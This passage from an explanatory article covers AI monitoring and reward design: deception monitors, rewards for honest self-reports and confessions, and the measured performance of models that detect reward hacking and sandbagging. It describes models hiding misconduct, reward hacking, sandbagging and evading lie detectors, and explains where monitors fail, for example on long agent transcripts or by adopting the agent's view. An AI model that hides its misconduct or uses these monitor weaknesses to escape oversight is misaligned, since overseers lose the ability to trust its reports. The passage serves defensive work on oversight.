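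Checking a reported fault is easier than finding one, which also helped the team label new proofs. The verifier analysed each proof several times, and the meta-verifier checked the analyses that reported faults. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses with the lowest grade, the proof got that grade. If it confirmed no faults, the proof got a 1. The team sent unclear cases to experts or discarded them. In the last two rounds of training, this process completely replaced human grading, and its labels agreed well with experts' judgments in spot checks.

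A deception monitor could work the same way by citing the false statement and the part of the record that contradicts it. But multiplying the two scores can distort the probabilities it reports. Suppose a monitor thinks there is a 30% chance that one statement is a lie, and the second check approves its reasons only if they are right. If it names the suspicion and reports 30%, it scores 0.51 when the statement is a lie and 0 otherwise, or 0.153 on average. If it writes that it found no lie and reports 0%, it scores 1 whenever the output is honest, or 0.70 on average. A monitor trained on this reward would stop mentioning suspicions it considers less than 50% likely to be right.

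Adding the two scores instead keeps 30% the best probability to report, whatever reasons the monitor gives, as long as the grade for those reasons doesn't depend on the reported probability. The second check should also test whether the cited evidence exists and supports that degree of suspicion, since a reasonable suspicion can turn out to be wrong.

### Rewarding honest self-reports

Shao and colleagues also trained the model that writes the proofs to judge its own work. The model had tended to claim its proofs were correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. The new reward gave 76% of the weight to the proof and 24% to the model's assessment of it. A model with a worthless proof received 0.24 for accurately describing its faults and nothing for calling it correct, while a model with a correct proof and an accurate assessment received 1. This gave the model a reason to admit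 a failure rather than hide it, but no reason to fail deliberately.

In OpenAI's work on confessions, published in December 2025, a model receives separate rewards for its answer and for a report, written afterward, on whether it followed its instructions. The reward for the report depends only on its honesty, and admitting misconduct doesn't lower the reward for the answer. This removes one reason to hide misconduct, but whoever grades the report still needs to find out what the model did. Training a model against an outside lie detector is less predictable. It can make the model either more honest or better at evading detection, depending partly on the share of lies the detector catches.

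### How well current monitors perform

Quan and colleagues also tested monitors without special training. They asked each model for the probability of reward hacking in about 5,000 outputs, half of which contained it, and counted 50% or higher as a flag. The table also estimates each model's total loss in the running example, assuming the same error rates. A judge who flags nothing has a total loss of 1,900 in that example.

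| Monitor | AUROC | False-positive rate | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 2.2% | 420 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 3.5% | 540 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 6.4% | 890 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 6.2% | 1,020 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 35.3% | 3,770 |

Qwen has the highest AUROC, but Gemini would do less harm at this cutoff. GPT-5 Nano catches about 85% of the reward hacking, but people would be better off ignoring it because it assigns a high probability of reward hacking to too many honest outputs. A higher cutoff might make it useful.

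The four stronger monitors had 25 to 28 percentage points lower recall on the two datasets of long agent runs with tools than on the other datasets. In the running example, losing 25 points of recall would add 475 to the loss. The two datasets also differ from the others in their tasks and labels, so the length of the runs may not be the only cause.

Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, tested the effect of length more directly by artificially extending records of an agent that makes bank transfers. When the records exceeded 30,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), standard monitors did worse than random guessing, rating the harmless runs as more suspicious than the malicious ones.

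Monitors can also be too trusting. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, used AI to read about 1,300 transcripts for its investigation of a 2026 hacking incident involving AI agents and the company Hugging Face. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the investigators spent roughly $400,000 on this analysis and warned that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

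Hall and Thompson tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on human-labelled METR transcripts. At a 5% false-positive rate, the best AI auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging, where a model hides what it can do. They could catch more only by raising more false alarms. In the running example, an auditor with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would raise 495 false alarms to catch 80 deceptive outputs. Its loss would be 875, much lower than the loss from flagging nothing but higher than the diligent judge's 685.

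Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are not a feasible way to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. That second use is harder when misbehaviour is rare. The auditor in the example flags 5.75% of outputs. A developer who knows its error rates can subtract the expected false alarms and correctly estimate that 1% of outputs are deceptive:

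(5.75% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) = 1%.

The estimate more than doubles to 2.3% if the developer believes the false-positive rate is 4% instead of 5%, and falls below zero if the developer believes it is 6%.
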